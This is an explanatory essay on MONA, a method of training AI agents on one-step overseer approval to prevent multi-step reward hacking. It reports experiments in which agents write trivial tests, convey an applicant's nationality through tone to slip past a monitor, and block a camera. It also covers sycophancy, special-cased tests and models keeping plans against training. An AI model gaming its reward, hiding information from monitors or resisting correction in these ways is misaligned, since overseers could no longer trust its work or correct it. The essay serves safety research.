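| Code | Trivial tests | Higher | Lower | MONA better on hidden tests |
| Loans | Nationality conveyed by tone | Near 1 | About 0.4 | Only MONA's decisions ignore nationality |
| Boxes | Blocked camera | About 2 | About 1 | Ordinary agent 0, MONA 1 |

The code result depends on how the second model scored the tests. Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author David Lindner for a podcast, pointed out that trivial tests can be correct. If the scores reflected only correctness, training with MONA would not favour careful tests over trivial ones. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, much as a human reviewer would find ten identical tests odd. The team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness.

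The loan experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused them. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention it. The task was also easy for MONA, because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit. Lindner expects MONA to do worse if the agent has to choose what to leave out.

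In the grid experiment, the approval came from a policy that the team had trained on the true objective. A designer with access to the true objective could train the agent on it directly, so this experiment shows what good approval can do but not how to get it. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to push in a box reliably, but too long a horizon brought back the exploit. Lindner recalls that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps worked.

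Farquhar and colleagues got similar results on larger grids. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent learned the exploit only at longer horizons. MONA also worked when they trained a neural network with PPO, the algorithm Li and colleagues used.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no stable exploit for MONA to prevent.

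### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on what happens after an action. In another version of the loan experiment, the team gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model reacted to tone.

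Information about outcomes helps when the outcome measure is right, but spreads the error when it is wrong. That is why the loan result can differ from Liang and colleagues' finding that chatbots gave better advice when simulated shoppers rated them after learning how a purchase had turned out. Liang's outcome measure matched what the shoppers wanted, while the outcome score in the loan experiment rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight will be safer than hindsight for systems more capable than people, because the outcomes of those systems' actions may be hard to judge.

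Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for the overseer to decide how much to approve of an action. In one of the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. The overseer can instead estimate how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. At the other extreme, the overseer could play out the whole task and use the final reward, but then MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

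A prediction market is an intermediate case. Traders might notice that a loan summary contains the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the summary will score highly. The overseer would then approve it without knowing why the traders bet that way.

Filan raised a related objection, which Richard Ngo had made to myopic training in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and its overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the finished book to sell well. They don't realise that it will sell well as propaganda for AI. This mistaken prediction makes the approval a badly specified reward, which encourages the first step of a harmful plan even though no reward from later steps is passed back to it.

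Lindner accepts that this can happen. It requires an overseer who foresees the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. Overseers who foresee neither have no reason to approve the first step, and those who foresee both will reject it. Lindner thinks that a person thinking through a plan is unlikely to foresee only the good result. Filan is less sure and gives the example of an AI system that delegates a task to a company or another program. The overseer may know that the delegate will meet its target but be unable to predict how.

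Ordinary mistakes in approval may do less harm. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah wrote a blog post about the work, also titled *MONA*, and one reader worried in the comments that an agent rewarded for looking good would be useless at real tasks. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the agent wastes a step, and the overseer can approve going back on the next one. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which should prevent many such mistakes.

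### Earlier short-horizon proposals

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that acts indefinitely but never plans more than N steps ahead, and gives three reasons why this could make a very capable agent safer. The agent would never start a plan that needs more than N steps to produce a reward, so its actions would be easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in how its reward function scores the distant future would have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

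The second reason applies to only some mistakes. The reward for average speed in the traffic simulator, for instance, went wrong within seconds. Holtman's agent also has nothing to replace the future it ignores, so with a small N it would empty the lake. Its fixed look-ahead moves forward with every step, so it can postpone endlessly, as Lattimore and Hutter's two-step planner does.

MONA's approval signal is closer to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that do whatever their overseer would approve of than to process supervision. Developers use that term for rewards on individual steps, but they often still train the agent on the sum of those rewards. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments were trained this way and still learned the exploits.

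*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a DeepMind paper, lists limiting an agent's planning horizon as one of several ways to prevent specification gaming that nobody can detect. Others include building agents that take the first action that is good enough, or that choose at random from the best few percent of actions. The paper warns that naive myopic training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term and are therefore unsuitable for many uses. It cites MONA as a way to avoid multi-step exploits.

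### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA does not stop an agent from exploiting its reward within a single step. In the code experiment, some agents special-cased the tests. The penalty for long programs, which is not part of MONA, removed the incentive to do this.

Sycophancy is another one-step exploit. Lindner says that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 therefore shows that a model trained with a short horizon can still learn bad behaviour if people approve of the wrong answers.

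Farquhar and colleagues argue in their blog post that one-step exploits are easier to deal with. A single step gives the agent fewer ways to deceive the overseer or tamper with the checks, and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. They expect most one-step exploits to produce useless rather than dangerous behaviour.

How well MONA works depends on what counts as a step. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. If a developer treated a coding agent's whole run as one step, MONA wouldn't discourage the agent from building a table of test answers. Shorter steps limit what the agent can do within each one, but the overseer has to make more judgments, which may be expensive.

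### The cost of doing without outcomes

A MONA agent will almost always earn a lower training score than an ordinary agent, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. In the three experiments, the MONA agents scored lower in training but did better on the true objective. But Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks in which the training score was flawed. When the score is right, a MONA agent can miss useful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

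In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use this example and think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because people couldn't have predicted its value.

Filan thinks this example understates what MONA could do. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they wouldn't have played it. For some other surprising moves by Go programs, people needed to look about ten moves ahead to see the point. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and is optimistic about MONA partly because judging is often easier than inventing. He often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't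 have thought of himself.

A longer horizon can make results worse before it makes them better, as in Samiei and colleagues' example with two branches. In a similar example in the MONA paper, an agent that looks one or three steps ahead ends with 91 points, but one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that shortening the horizon always trades performance for safety, though they expect it usually does.

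Competition could still push developers towards long horizons. Developers often can't measure the true objective, so they would see only that the MONA agent had a lower score. One reader of the blog post asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah replied that it often lowers the score and that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. The paper also advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

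That advice now looks less sound. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the Hugging Face break-in make the benefit of preventing long exploits easier to see, but they don't show that MONA would have prevented either incident. Farquhar and colleagues hope, in what they call a gamble, that enough people would support a design that is safe and good enough, even if it isn't the most capable possible.

Tests in more realistic settings are needed to judge whether the tradeoff is acceptable. Lindner said in 2025 that such tests had become easier because language models had improved at multi-step tasks. He particularly wanted to see MONA tried on models that reason at length before answering, since they might learn to hide information in their written reasoning.

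One reader of the blog post proposed an extension to recover some of the performance lost under MONA. A weaker, trusted model would make the decisions, and a stronger model would earn reward only when the weaker one approved its advice. The weaker model could keep learning from outcomes, so the pair might do better than MONA. But as someone pointed out in reply, a weaker model trained this way would learn to accept whatever advice earned the most reward, and would stop limiting what the stronger model could do.

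### Plans that training doesn't reward

Training an agent on one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it will plan only one step ahead. Language models learn from text written by people who plan, so they can follow a plan without being rewarded for its later steps. A model might also have acquired its own goals and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and offer no guarantee against them. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that another part of the training process, such as selecting the best-performing versions, could restore the incentive that MONA removes.

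One grid experiment tested whether MONA could remove an exploit that an agent had already learned. The team took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. MONA therefore doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering exploits.

But the agent was a small neural network that couldn't understand its own training. Lindner accepts that a model that already plans far ahead could try to keep training from removing its plans. He expects MONA to make training less likely to produce such a model.
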